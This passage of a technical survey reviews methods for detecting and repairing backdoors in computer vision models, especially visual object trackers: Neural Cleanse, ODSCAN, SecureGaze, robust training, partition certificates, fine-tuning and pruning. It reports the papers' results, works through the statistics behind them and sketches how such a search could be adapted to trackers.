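The standard method comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019). Its example is a face-recognition model that identifies every face as Bill Gates if a particular symbol is in the picture. The pattern that must be added to pictures to make this model identify every face as Bill Gates should be much smaller than the pattern required for any other person, so Neural Cleanse measures the size required for each person.

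The search has two unknowns. The pattern *p* is a set of colours, and the mask *m* has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture there. Applying both to a picture *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*.

For a class *y*, the defender takes a small set of clean pictures and adjusts *m* and *p* by gradient descent to minimise

mean *L*(*M*(*x*′), *y*) + λ Σ *m*.

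Here *M* is the suspect model and *L* is the classification loss, which is low when the model assigns the altered pictures to *y*. The second term adds up the values in the mask, so a larger λ favours smaller patterns.

The defender repeats this for every class and looks for a mask that is abnormally small. If *s* is the size of one mask and *s*₀ is the median size, the anomaly index is

|*s* − *s*₀| / (1.4826 × MAD),

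where the median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of all the distances |*s* − *s*₀|. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. As *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains, the defender takes a class with an index above 2 to be the attacker's target.

Suppose ten classes need masks of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the class with the 12-pixel mask has an index of 5.7. The class with the next smallest mask, at 60 pixels, has an index of only 1.1.

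*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of the threshold, that a model with an index above 2 has a 95 per cent chance of being an outlier. The rate of false alarms could be well above the 5 per cent this seems to imply, because it rises with the number of classes. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3 per cent of ordinary masks would be small enough to exceed the threshold by chance. A clean model with ten classes would then have a 21 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 classes would have a 63 per cent chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mask sizes may not be normally distributed.

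Several attacks evade Neural Cleanse. In tests of the mode-mixture attack, clean and backdoored models had almost the same index on two of three datasets, and on the third the backdoored model stayed under the threshold. The multi-channel attack can have several target classes, which may make any one small mask look less unusual. Its highest index on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, was 1.65. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse missed the real trigger whichever target class the attacker chose. All three results come from papers that propose attacks, and Neural Cleanse performs poorly with the wrong settings, so the results may overstate its weakness. Still, they agree with *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, which concludes that reverse-engineering works against reused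 patches but works poorly against triggers that change between inputs.

### What is missing in a tracker

Neural Cleanse needs a finite list of wrong answers to try, but a tracker outputs a box with four continuous coordinates, so there is no such list. A defender could use a coarse grid of boxes, but 25 by 25 positions with ten widths and ten heights already make 62,500 boxes, each needing its own search.

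Even that scan would miss untargeted attacks such as FSBA and BadTrack, which may produce a different wrong box in every video. A single search for any pattern that makes the tracker fail would cover them, but it would yield only one mask, with no others to compare its size against.

### Searching among boxes

Object detectors are closer to trackers than classifiers are, because detectors and trackers both predict boxes. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for four kinds of detector backdoor. The trigger may change an object's label, make an object disappear, make a false object appear, or shift an object's box.

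Searching for a trigger is hardest when the attack shifts a box. A picture 300 pixels square contains about two billion possible boxes, and the defender doesn't know where the trigger belongs or where the box should end up. ODSCAN avoids most of this work by using the detector's fixed set of candidate boxes, nearly all of which the detector labels "background". SSD, a common detector, has 8,732 candidates, which cover the picture densely enough that most randomly drawn boxes overlap one by at least half. ODSCAN can therefore treat a shifted box as two label changes, in which the candidate on the real object becomes background and a background candidate beside it becomes the object.

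ODSCAN first pastes random patches on or near objects in a few clean pictures, usually about 20 per class. It records which wrong classes gain the most confidence and keeps the five most promising pairs of original and target class. For each pair it optimises a patch, at first trying to change all the relevant candidate boxes at once. After this warm-up, it multiplies each candidate's loss by the detector's current confidence in the target class, which concentrates the search on the few boxes that are starting to change. ODSCAN does all this before the detector discards weak and overlapping boxes, because discarding is an all-or-nothing step that gives gradient descent no useful gradient.

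Cheng, Shen and colleagues also had to search for triggers that work only in their exact form. An attacker who controls training can teach the model to ignore near copies, which leaves little to guide the search. In one case, Neural Cleanse failed to recover a grey triangle even when given the correct position, size and target class. ODSCAN, which restricts the patch to a polygon and adjusts both its outline and its colours, recovered the triangle almost exactly. In a test on 12 backdoored detectors, ODSCAN identified 11, but only 6 when the patch was restricted to a square.

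The main tests used detectors from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

| Method | Backdoored detectors found | Clean detectors wrongly flagged | Average time per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, adapted | 34.9% | 19.9% | 50.6 hours |
| TABOR, adapted | 31.8% | 9.6% | 52.8 hours |
| ODSCAN | 95.4% | 5.9% | 0.12 hours |

The older methods did badly even though the experimenters set each one's threshold to maximise its accuracy. On the hidden test set of the harder competition round, ODSCAN had a ROC-AUC of 0.926, against 0.763 for the next best entry. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

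The results for disappearing objects matter most for trackers, because BadTrack also works by turning the object into background. ODSCAN identified 44 of the 47 detectors that had this kind of backdoor, so inversion can detect an attack that only hides the object. However, ODSCAN chooses where to search using the detector's named classes, which trackers lack.

### Searching without a list of targets

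A gaze estimation model takes a picture of a face and predicts the direction in which the person is looking. Its output is continuous, like a tracker's, and the attacks studied so far make it output one chosen direction whenever the trigger is present. *SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for a change to the pictures that makes the model's outputs for different faces agree. This avoids testing every direction, because the triggered outputs should cluster around whichever direction the attacker chose.

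Their search trains a small network that alters each face, and minimises

λ₁ · (variance of the predicted directions) + λ₂ · *r* + (average change to the picture).

The last layer of a gaze model computes each output from the length of the model's internal feature vector and that vector's angle to a fixed set of weights. These angles vary far less than usual when a trigger is present. The term *r* is the variance of the angles with the change divided by their variance without it. In models that Du and colleagues backdoored with four different attacks, this ratio was between 0.03 and 0.05.

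Without limits, the search tended to blur the eyes instead of finding the trigger, because the model also gives similar outputs for everyone when the eyes are obscured. SecureGaze therefore measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel and limits changes where sensitivity is high. A search on a tracker would face the same problem, since it could meet its objective by covering the object.

To decide how small a change is suspicious, Du and colleagues ran the search on ten clean models and set the threshold two standard deviations below those models' average. They tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack. On the MPIIFaceGaze dataset, SecureGaze found all 20 backdoored models for every attack but wrongly flagged 3 of the 20 clean ones. On GazeCapture, it missed one backdoored model across all five attacks and wrongly flagged 2 clean ones. Over four of these attacks, its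 ROC-AUC was 0.998 on MPIIFaceGaze and 0.986 on GazeCapture, while an adapted Neural Cleanse scored 0.385 and 0.419, worse than random guessing.

If scores are normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations should flag about 2 per cent of clean models, but it flagged 10 or 15 per cent. Twenty clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, and on three further datasets SecureGaze flagged none of 60. Still, a threshold based on ten models is evidently rough.

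The method also depends on the feature term. Without it, SecureGaze flagged every model, clean or not. An attacker who trained the backdoor to keep the angles varied could lower SecureGaze's accuracy from 92.5 to 67.5 per cent, but this made the backdoor much less precise, raising the average distance from the attacker's chosen direction from 1.5 to 10.8 degrees. Du and colleagues note that a large trigger might also go undetected with their fixed threshold, and they leave models with several triggers and targets to later work.

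### Triggers that are not a single patch

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger replaces a few pixels in the same way every time. A colour filter or a slight warping of the whole picture breaks this assumption. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, search for a different way of representing the picture in which the trigger is a simple patch. If φ converts a picture to this representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back, the altered picture is

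*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*) · φ(*x*) + *m* · *t*),

where *t* is the pattern in the new representation. Neural Cleanse is the special case in which φ does nothing. UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for *m* and *t*. It requires the round trip to return nearly the original picture, keeps the mask below 10 per cent of the space, and keeps the altered picture visibly similar to the original. It also requires the features that respond to the trigger to determine the label whatever the rest of the picture contains.

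The table gives the success rate of the recovered triggers on backdoored ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Injected trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Kelvin colour filter | 67.5% | 94.6% |
| Warping | 61.9% | 100.0% |
| Reduced colour depth | 55.8% | 99.3% |

These figures measure how well a recovered trigger works on a backdoored model, but not how often the search finds an equally effective pattern in a clean one. A search with more freedom has more chances to find such a pattern. In a separate test, removing the requirement on the features lowered the average success rate from 94.3 to 64.6 per cent, so the freedom to choose a representation did not help much by itself. UNICORN still tries every label in turn, which isn't possible with a tracker.

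Some triggers have parts that do nothing alone. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) studies models that answer questions about pictures and have backdoors that need both a patch in the picture and a particular word in the question. A search for the patch alone gets little guidance, because even the correct patch has no effect without the word, so TIJO searches for both together. The model first passes the picture through an object detector that may drop the patch, so TIJO searches for the visual part in the features that the detector outputs instead of in the pixels.

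On models with two-part triggers, searching for the visual part and the word together gave a ROC-AUC of 0.92. Searching for the visual part alone gave 0.67, searching for the word alone gave 0.46, and Neural Cleanse gave 0.50. Sur and colleagues assume that the detector is clean, and they make the final decision with a classifier trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored.

A tracker also takes two inputs, the template and the search region, and TAT works only if the trigger is in both. A defender who optimised a pattern in one crop at a time would probably miss the trigger, for the same reason that the separate searches failed here.

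### Avoiding the search

REFINE (2025), a defence for image classifiers, does not need to recover the trigger. It leaves the suspect model unchanged but trains a second network that transforms every input strongly enough to disrupt a trigger. It also reassigns the model's output labels so that the transformed images can still be classified correctly. A tracker has no class labels to reassign, and a strong transformation could shift the object or change its outline, which would change the correct box. Using REFINE for tracking would therefore require a new form of output mapping.

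Another option is to train a classifier on the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored. Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested two such methods, MNTD and ULP, on object detectors from the TrojAI competition. MNTD had an average ROC-AUC of 0.73 and ULP 0.61, compared with 0.94 for ODSCAN. Both did best when all the models had the same training data. The competition supplied 185 training detectors in its harder round, and a defender would first have to build a similar collection of trackers.

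### What the search would look like for a tracker

The following search is a construction from these methods, not a tested defence. The defender collects *N* pairs of crops from clean videos, each with a template, a search region and the object's true box *B*ᵢ. The pattern goes on the object and changes size with it. Selecting the highest-scoring cell of the score map is another all-or-nothing step, so the defender uses all the cells and weights them by confidence:

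minimise (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σ_c *w*ᵢ(*c*) · IoU(*b*ᵢ(*c*), *B*ᵢ) + λ Σ *m*.

Here *b*ᵢ(*c*) is the box that the tracker predicts at cell *c*, and *w*ᵢ(*c*) is the share of its confidence in that cell, so the shares for one crop add up to 1. The inner sum is the expected overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Reducing it shifts the tracker's confidence to boxes that miss the object. The last term keeps the pattern small.

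The pattern's position has to match the way the backdoor works, so one search is not enough.

| Attack to look for | Where the defender puts the pattern | What the search minimises |
|---|---|---|
| FSBA, trigger in the first frame | Template only | Expected overlap with the true box |
| BadTrack | Search region, on the object | Expected overlap with the true box |
| TAT | Template, and search region away from the object | Distance between the predicted box and the pattern |
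| Change of box size | Template and search region, on the object | Predicted size relative to true size, then its inverse |

Searching for low variance, as SecureGaze does, would reward normal tracking as well as the last two attacks. Both attacks have a constant effect. Under TAT, for instance, the distance between the box and the trigger hardly varies. But a clean tracker that follows its object correctly also keeps a constant distance from a pattern fixed to that object, and its box always has about the right size. The defender can avoid this problem for TAT by placing the pattern away from the object, at a different position in each pair. For the attack on box size, the defender has to look for a change in the average instead.

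Pairs of crops also don't show how small errors build up over a video. After the search, the defender should add the recovered pattern to full-length clean videos that the search did not use, run the tracker on them, and measure how far the AUC falls. This test also shows whether the pattern works on objects it was not optimised for.

### A pattern alone proves little

Clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. Cheng, Shen and colleagues found that many optimised patches fool clean detectors more than half the time. In one clean model, a patch that resembled a planted trigger changed the label of a traffic sign in 60 per cent of cases, partly because it hid some of the sign. ODSCAN therefore flags a model only if a patch succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time and the average confidence in the wrong answer is at least 0.8. Without the confidence test, it wrongly flagged 4 of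 12 clean detectors instead of 1. The confidence margin is still narrow, because patches on clean detectors averaged 0.8 in a comparison of five such patches with five recovered triggers.

Sur and colleagues similarly found that some clean models had a search loss near zero, which they call "natural trojans". Patterns that switched the answer were so common in clean models that the success rate of a two-part trigger was almost useless for detection, with a ROC-AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.92 for the search loss.

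Trackers have the same weakness, since universal perturbations make untampered Siamese trackers follow the wrong path. So finding a pattern that makes a suspect tracker lose its object does not prove that the tracker has a backdoor. The size the pattern needs to be is more informative. A defender could find the smallest pattern that halves the tracker's AUC and compare it with the smallest one for clean trackers of the same design. BadTrack's default pattern covers about 2 per cent of an object 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and a clean tracker should rarely fail so badly with so little of the object covered.

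The comparison needs several clean trackers, because pattern size will vary among them too. Suppose the defender flags a suspect only if its pattern is smaller than those of all *n* clean trackers. If the suspect is in fact clean and comparable to the others, it has a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of having the smallest pattern. Ten clean trackers therefore give a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent, and 19 give 5 per cent.

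The baseline makes more sense for a model-sharing site or a testing laboratory, which could train the 19 clean trackers once and use them to check hundreds of uploads. A single user who had that many trustworthy trackers of the same design would hardly need the suspect one. That user could still try the recovered pattern on one unrelated, trusted tracker. If that tracker also fails, the pattern probably exploits a general weakness or hides too much of the object. If it keeps tracking, the result is ambiguous, because an optimised patch may fool only the model it was made for.

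### Triggers that change over time

A search for a static trigger has a manageable number of unknowns, since a colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If the patch can differ in each of 32 frames, there are 393,216. The trigger that Li, Wang and colleagues divided over time covers the full picture, which means about 4.8 million values for a 32-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels.

Gradient descent can handle millions of values, although each step takes longer on video. The greater problem is that clean models are easier to fool when the search can adjust more values. For a small change δ, a model's response is roughly the sum of *g*ⱼδⱼ, where *g*ⱼ is its sensitivity to value *j*. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible response is ε Σ|*g*ⱼ|. Changing 32 patches of similar sensitivity can therefore produce about 32 times the response of changing one. The search then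 finds effective patterns in both clean and backdoored models, which makes them harder to tell apart. Searching over more values also requires more clean videos, or the pattern will fit only the videos used in the search.

The defender can limit the search by assuming something about how the trigger changes. One option is smoothness, for example by optimising five patches and blending between them for the frames in between. Another is low rank, which means building every frame's patch from a few basic patterns:

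*p*(*t*) = *a*₁(*t*)*q*₁ + … + *a*ᵣ(*t*)*q*ᵣ.

The patterns *q* stay the same throughout the clip, and only their strengths *a*(*t*) change. A third option is to allow only a few frequencies, which makes the trigger a sum of a few waves. The table shows these limits applied to 32 colour patches of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Assumption | Values to find | Triggers it allows | Triggers it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
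| None | 393,216 | Any sequence of patches | None of these |
| Same patch in every frame | 12,288 | Static patches | Anything that changes |
| Five patches with blending | 61,440 | Gradual changes | Flicker and one-frame flashes |
| Rank 2 | 24,640 | Flicker, flashes, one moving wave | Patches that move through many positions |
| One patch and its path | 12,352 | A moving patch | Patches that change appearance |
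| 8 × 8 × 4 lowest frequencies in each colour | 768 | Broad, slow waves | Small sharp patches, flashes, fine detail |

Low rank allows more than it may seem to. A one-frame flash has rank 1, because it is a single pattern whose strength is zero in all the other frames. A wave travelling across the picture has rank 2, since

cos(*kx* − ω*t*) = cos(*kx*) cos(ω*t*) + sin(*kx*) sin(ω*t*).

But a patch that jumps between eight separate positions has rank 8, although one patch and a path describe it completely.

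Limiting the search to certain frequencies would best suit the trigger of Li, Wang and colleagues, because they built it from a set of waves. The smaller example has 131,072 possible frequencies in each colour. Keeping only the lowest ones is a guess, but it has some chance of working because their backdoored models also responded to low frequencies that the trigger did not use. A search limited in this way would miss an ordinary BadNets patch, so the defender would have to run a static search too.

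None of these assumptions covers frame lag or motion blur, which alter the video without adding a pattern. Finding these triggers takes hardly any search. The defender can delay the frames by one, two or three steps, or try a range of blur lengths and directions, and compare the suspect tracker's errors with those of clean trackers.

The number of patches should also match the number of images the tracker receives at once. For a Siamese tracker or OSTrack, two patches, or 24,576 values, cover every way a 64-by-64 trigger can affect a single prediction. Searching over 32 frames makes sense only for trackers that combine information from many frames.

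## Training on suspect data and repairing a backdoored tracker

A defender who recovers the right trigger still has a backdoored tracker. The defender can either repair it or train a new one with a robust method, which limits the effect of any poison in the data. Robust training can help only against attacks like BadTrack that alter just the data, because in FSBA and TAT the attacker runs the training. The clean-label version of BadTrack is a hard test for robust training, since its bounding boxes are correct and its pattern sits in background that the tracker should reject anyway.

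Neither Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested robust training, so the case for or against each method rests mostly on its assumptions.

### Unlearning what the model learns fastest

Yige Li and colleagues proposed anti-backdoor learning in 2021. A classifier usually learns a trigger sooner than it learns real objects, because one fixed pattern is enough to predict the label. The defender first trains with the loss

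sign(*L* − γ) · *L*,

where *L* is a sample's ordinary loss and γ is a floor. When a sample's loss drops below the floor, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Ordinary samples hover around the floor, while poisoned ones tend to fall through it. The defender sets aside the 1 per cent of samples with the lowest loss, then continues training while deliberately raising the loss on that 1 per cent. This weakens the link between trigger and label even if the defender has isolated only a small part of the poison.

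Trackers can learn a trigger quickly too. After the first of 50 epochs of FSBA training, SiamFC's precision on OTB100 was 63.9 per cent on ordinary videos and 40.3 per cent with the trigger in the first frame. But FSBA uses a training loss designed to produce that gap.

The assumption mostly fails with clean-label BadTrack, because a low loss is normal for background. BadTrack's default pattern also hardly changes the average loss of a frame, since it touches at most four of the 256 patches in OSTrack's search region.

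Scoring small tiles separately would reduce this dilution but wouldn't make the poison distinctive. With 64 tiles per search region, about 0.16 per cent of all tiles contain the pattern, as calculated earlier. Even if those tiles had the lowest losses, they would make up only 16 per cent of the isolated group. The rest would be harmless background, and raising the loss on it would teach the tracker to mistake sky and road for the object.

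The method is better suited to other kinds of poisoned tracker data. When the attacker falsifies bounding boxes so that they sit on a pattern, the loss should start high and fall quickly once the tracker learns the pattern. The method might also detect the clean-label attack of Gu and colleagues, because a pattern on the object in both crops makes them unusually easy to match. No published study has tested either prediction.

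### Learning features before labels

Decoupled training, which Kunzhe Huang and colleagues introduced in 2022, delays the use of labels. The defender first trains the backbone without labels, for example by teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. The defender then freezes the backbone and trains a small classifier on the labels. Samples that this classifier still gets wrong probably have false labels, so the defender discards those labels, keeps the pictures, and retrains the whole model on the labelled and unlabelled pictures together.

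The reasoning is that false labels pull poisoned pictures together in feature space. Without those labels, a picture of a dog with a patch on it should stay near other pictures of dogs. Clean-label BadTrack doesn't use false labels. The tiles with the pattern really are background, so the small classifier classifies them correctly and the defender keeps them as trustworthy examples. The frozen backbone might slow the attack, but the last step trains all the weights on the poisoned tiles.

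BadTrack succeeds against the standard version of OSTrack, whose backbone is first trained without labels to fill in missing patches of still pictures. This suggests that starting with label-free features is not enough to stop the attack, but it doesn't test decoupled training, because OSTrack then trains the backbone on boxes straight away. In the action-recognition tests described earlier, a simplified version of decoupled training also failed to stop an ordinary dirty-label patch.

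### Limiting the influence of each sample

A third method restricts how far any one sample can move the model. The defender computes the gradient *g*ᵢ of each sample in a batch of size *B*, shortens it if it is longer than a limit *C*, adds random noise, and updates the model with

(1/*B*) × [Σ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise].

The noise has standard deviation σ*C* in each direction. This procedure comes from differential privacy, which uses it to stop a model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. Min Du, Jia and Song applied it to backdoors in 2020. If the model can't learn a rare trigger, poisoned samples keep a high loss and stand out.

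The method assumes that poison is rare. Suppose all poisoned gradients point the same way and reach the limit. After *T* batches with a poisoning rate *p*, their combined push is *pBTC*, while the noise has grown only to σ*C*√*T*. The ratio is

*pB*√*T* / σ.

SiamRPN++ trains in batches of 28. With σ = 1 and 10,000 batches, poisoning one sample in 100,000 gives a push-to-noise ratio of 0.03, while poisoning 10 per cent of samples gives a ratio of 280. At the higher rate, the push would still be 2.8 times the noise even if the poisoned gradients were only a hundredth as long as the limit.

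The labels of clean-label background poison are easy to predict, so its gradients may well be too small for clipping to affect. Its low loss also hides it from searches for samples that stand out.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what the defender counts as one sample. Under the guarantee, changing one sample alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a small failure probability. For *k* samples the factor becomes *e*^(*k*ε). If each frame counts as a sample, poisoning a whole 100-frame video raises the factor to *e*^(100ε), which is too large to offer useful protection for any usual ε. Combining all gradients from one video before clipping would restore the guarantee for a single poisoned video, but not for the 1,000 poisoned videos in a collection of 10,000 with a 10 per cent poisoning rate.

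### Replacing the background

Huang and colleagues suggest splicing, blending or regenerating training backgrounds to eliminate their attack's trigger, but they didn't test this defence. They warn that background knowledge is crucial to a tracker and that the changes should preserve its meaning. Unlike the other methods, this one assumes only that the poison is in the background, as it is in clean-label BadTrack.

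Replacing backgrounds works only if the new ones come from outside the suspect collection. Swapping them between videos in the collection achieves nothing, because 10 per cent of the backgrounds still contain the pattern and the tracker still learns to reject it. Blending random pairs of frames in equal parts would halve the pattern's strength but put it in 19 per cent of frames, nearly twice as many, and it's unclear which change would matter more.

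The defender could remove the pattern altogether by keeping the template-sized square around the object and replacing the outer three quarters of the search region with trusted footage. In the earlier example of an object 100 pixels wide and 60 high, BadTrack's pattern is centred about 119 pixels from the object's centre, while the edge of the template crop is about 80 pixels away. An attacker could move the pattern closer, but it would then appear in the template crop too, which Huang and colleagues deliberately avoid.

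Replacing the background with random trusted footage would often remove similar objects, such as other cyclists around the one the tracker is following, and trackers learn a lot from these. The tracker might also learn to detect the seam between the original and replacement footage. Regenerating the original background with an image model would preserve its content better, but a model that reproduces the scene faithfully might also reproduce the chessboard. Neither method would remove a pattern on the object itself, as in the attack of Gu and colleagues.

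A simpler change, also untested, is to paste pieces of background onto objects during training while keeping the boxes correct, so that the tracker learns not to reject an object because of one odd patch. If the pieces came from the four positions that BadTrack uses, about 2.5 per cent of them would contain the trigger and serve as counterexamples to the backdoor. Pieces containing the trigger would be rarer if the attacker varied the positions.

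### Voting among separately trained models

A partition certificate depends only on how much poison there is, so unlike the methods so far, it doesn't require guessing what the poison looks like. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A poisoned sample can affect only the classifier that trained on its part.

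In the worst case, a corrupted classifier takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is certain to survive *r* corrupted parts as long as

2*r* < *n*₁ − *n*₂.

If 100 classifiers vote 80 to 20, the lead is 60, so the result stays the same with up to 29 corrupted parts, or 30 if ties go to the original winner. How much corrupted video that amounts to depends on how the defender divided the data.

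| Division of the data | What can corrupt one part | Poison that a 60-vote lead survives in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| By frame | One frame | About 30 frames |
| By video | One video | About 30 videos, or 3,000 frames at 100 frames each |
| By contributor | One contributor | About 30 contributors, however many videos each supplied |

If the defender divided the data by frame and assigned frames at random, one fully poisoned video of 100 frames would reach about 63 of the 100 parts, so that video could overturn the vote. Division by frame would hardly work for trackers anyway, because training needs pairs of frames from the same video, and each part would get about one frame of that video. The defender should also assign videos by a fixed identifier. If the assignment depended on the file's contents, altering a video could move it to another part and change two parts instead of one.

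The guarantee covers correctly labelled background poison, falsified boxes and triggers spread over time. It doesn't cover a poisoned backbone that every model starts from. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes attacks in which a compromised pre-trained encoder passes its backdoor on to the models built from it.

Trackers need a different voting rule, since they will rarely output exactly the same box. For numerical predictions, Hammoudeh and Lowd replaced the majority vote with the median in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022). With 101 trackers, the median position of the box's left edge is the 51st value in order. Corrupting 30 trackers can move the median no further than the 21st or 81st of the original values. The defender does the same for the other three edges.

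If those limits lie within 3 pixels of the median for every edge of a 100-by-60 box, the box from the corrupted vote still has an IoU of at least about 0.85 with the original. If the trackers disagree widely, the limits are far apart and the certificate is weak. The certificate bounds only how far the poison could have moved the box, and the original box may itself be wrong.

Each tracker should follow the object through the whole video independently. If the defender used the median box to centre the next search region for every tracker, the corrupted trackers could influence the search regions of the uncorrupted ones, and the guarantee for one frame would not carry over to the next. But independent trackers will lose the object at different times, so their boxes will spread out in long videos and the certificate will weaken.

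Scale is the larger obstacle. Dividing GOT-10k's 10,000 or so videos into 100 parts leaves about 100 videos per tracker, which is very little for a model that should follow any object. A certificate that covers 30 poisoned videos would correspond to a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent. To cover the usual 10 per cent, the defender would need a lead of more than 2,000 votes, and so more than 2,000 trackers, each trained on fewer than five videos. Running 100 trackers also takes about 100 times as much computation per frame as running one.

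Certificates of this kind seem more realistic against an outsider who slips a few videos into a large collection than against the attacks in the tracker literature. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists certifiable defences among the field's persistent gaps.

### Fine-tuning on clean videos

Repair starts from a trained tracker, so it can be tried against FSBA as well as BadTrack. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or continuing to train the tracker on clean videos in the hope of removing the backdoor.

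Li and colleagues fine-tuned a SiamFC++ backdoored with FSBA for 20 epochs, as many as in its original training, but on far less data. They used a 5 or 10 per cent sample of clean data, either from the original training collections or from GOT-10k, which the tracker hadn't seen. In all four cases, precision on OTB100 was still more than 40 points lower with the trigger than without it. If ordinary precision stayed near 84 per cent, precision with the trigger was below 44 per cent, compared with 25.5 before fine-tuning and 80.9 for a clean-trained tracker.

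Fine-tuning did somewhat better against clean-label BadTrack. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned SiamRPN++ on 5 per cent of the clean training data for 20 epochs, which raised EAO on triggered VOT2018 videos from 0.075 to about 0.2. A clean-trained tracker scores 0.334 on the same videos, so fine-tuning recovered a little under half of the lost EAO.

They then fine-tuned on all of the clean training data. After 20 epochs, performance on triggered videos still hadn't fully recovered, and performance on ordinary videos had fallen, which they attribute to overfitting. They point out that this takes as much effort as training a clean tracker from scratch. A defender with that much clean data should train a new tracker instead, because it wouldn't have the backdoor.

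Backdoors survive partly because clean videos never show the trigger. If some weights matter only when the trigger is present, the loss on clean videos doesn't depend on them and gives them no gradient. Only weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, still changes them. At SiamRPN++'s initial learning rate of 0.005 and decay of 0.0005, such a weight would keep about 78 per cent of its value after 100,000 steps. The partial recovery from BadTrack suggests that its backdoor isn't confined to such weights. This is plausible because the tracker uses some of the same mechanisms to reject ordinary background.

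Fine-tuning should therefore work better if the clean videos activate the backdoor. For a tracker, unlearning would mean pasting a recovered trigger onto objects in the training videos while keeping the box labels correct. How well this works depends on how accurately the trigger is recovered, and in the action-recognition tests described earlier, the recovered pattern was wrong.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, find that fine-tuning all the weights on little data overfits and makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and learns a mask over the neurons, with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. They report that it can remove a backdoor with one sample from each class, and that it works for object detection and video action recognition. Nobody seems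 to have tried it on a tracker, where "one sample from each class" would have no obvious meaning.

### Pruning and mode connectivity repair

Pruning is based on the assumption that a backdoor is encoded in neurons that activate only weakly on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the model, finds the channels with the weakest activations, and removes them. Li and colleagues pruned channels in the last layers of SiamFC++'s backbone, using 5 per cent of the clean training samples to measure the activations.

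Mode connectivity repair combines two models. The defender takes two sets of weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and trains a curve between them on clean data. One common curve is

*w*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²*w*₁ + 2*t*(1 − *t*)θ + *t*²*w*₂,

where training adjusts only θ, so that every point on the curve performs well on clean data. The ends of the curve are the original models, both of which may have backdoors. For classifiers, models near the middle often keep their accuracy but lose the backdoor. Li and colleagues trained a second backdoored tracker from a different random start, trained the curve for 100 epochs, and took the midpoint, *t* = 0.5.

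The table gives precision on OTB100 when the trigger appears only in the first frame. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of the precision lost to the backdoor that the repair restored. Full recovery would be the clean-trained tracker's 80.9 per cent.

| Repair of SiamFC++ under FSBA | Precision, no trigger | Precision, trigger shown | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
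| None | 84.0 | 25.5 | – |
| Pruning 5% of channels | 51.0 | 26.7 | 2% |
| Pruning 20% | 50.4 | 29.0 | 6% |
| Pruning 30% | 43.3 | 21.7 | −7% |
| Mode connectivity, 5% clean data | 82.0 | 17.3 | −15% |
| Mode connectivity, 10% clean data | 84.1 | 22.1 | −6% |

Pruning ruined the tracker without removing the backdoor. At the lowest pruning rate, the gap between ordinary and triggered precision narrowed from 58 points to 24, but only because ordinary precision collapsed. A repair test that reported only the gap would wrongly suggest that pruning had weakened the backdoor.

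Oddly, removing the 5 per cent of channels with the weakest responses lowered precision by 33 points, while removing another 15 per cent lowered it by less than one more. Some of the weakest channels were evidently still useful. A tracker compares two sets of features, and a channel that responds weakly might still help to tell the object from its surroundings. Li and colleagues don't mention fine-tuning the tracker after pruning, which is the usual second step for classifiers and might have restored some of the lost precision. Their test is therefore only weak evidence against pruning followed by fine-tuning, though it is fair evidence against pruning alone.

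Huang and colleagues pruned OSTrack, which has attention heads instead of convolutional channels. They masked the heads, starting with the least important, and measured tracking on LaSOT. As they masked more heads, tracking got worse on ordinary videos and slightly better on triggered ones, but the triggered score never returned to a normal level. BadTrack's plausible explanation is that its backdoor makes the object look like background, and that a tracker can't do without the heads that recognise background.

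Mode connectivity lowered ordinary tracking performance by at most two points, but it made the trigger more damaging. Li and colleagues conjecture that tracking is too complex for a repair that works frame by frame. They didn't test this explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with an attack that needs only one frame. The trackers at both ends of their curve also had backdoors from the same attack, so the midpoint may have kept what they had in common, although the method is supposed to handle that. A curve between the suspect tracker and an independently trained clean one would be more likely to work, but someone with a clean tracker wouldn't need the repair.

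### Repair tests on a promptable segmentation model

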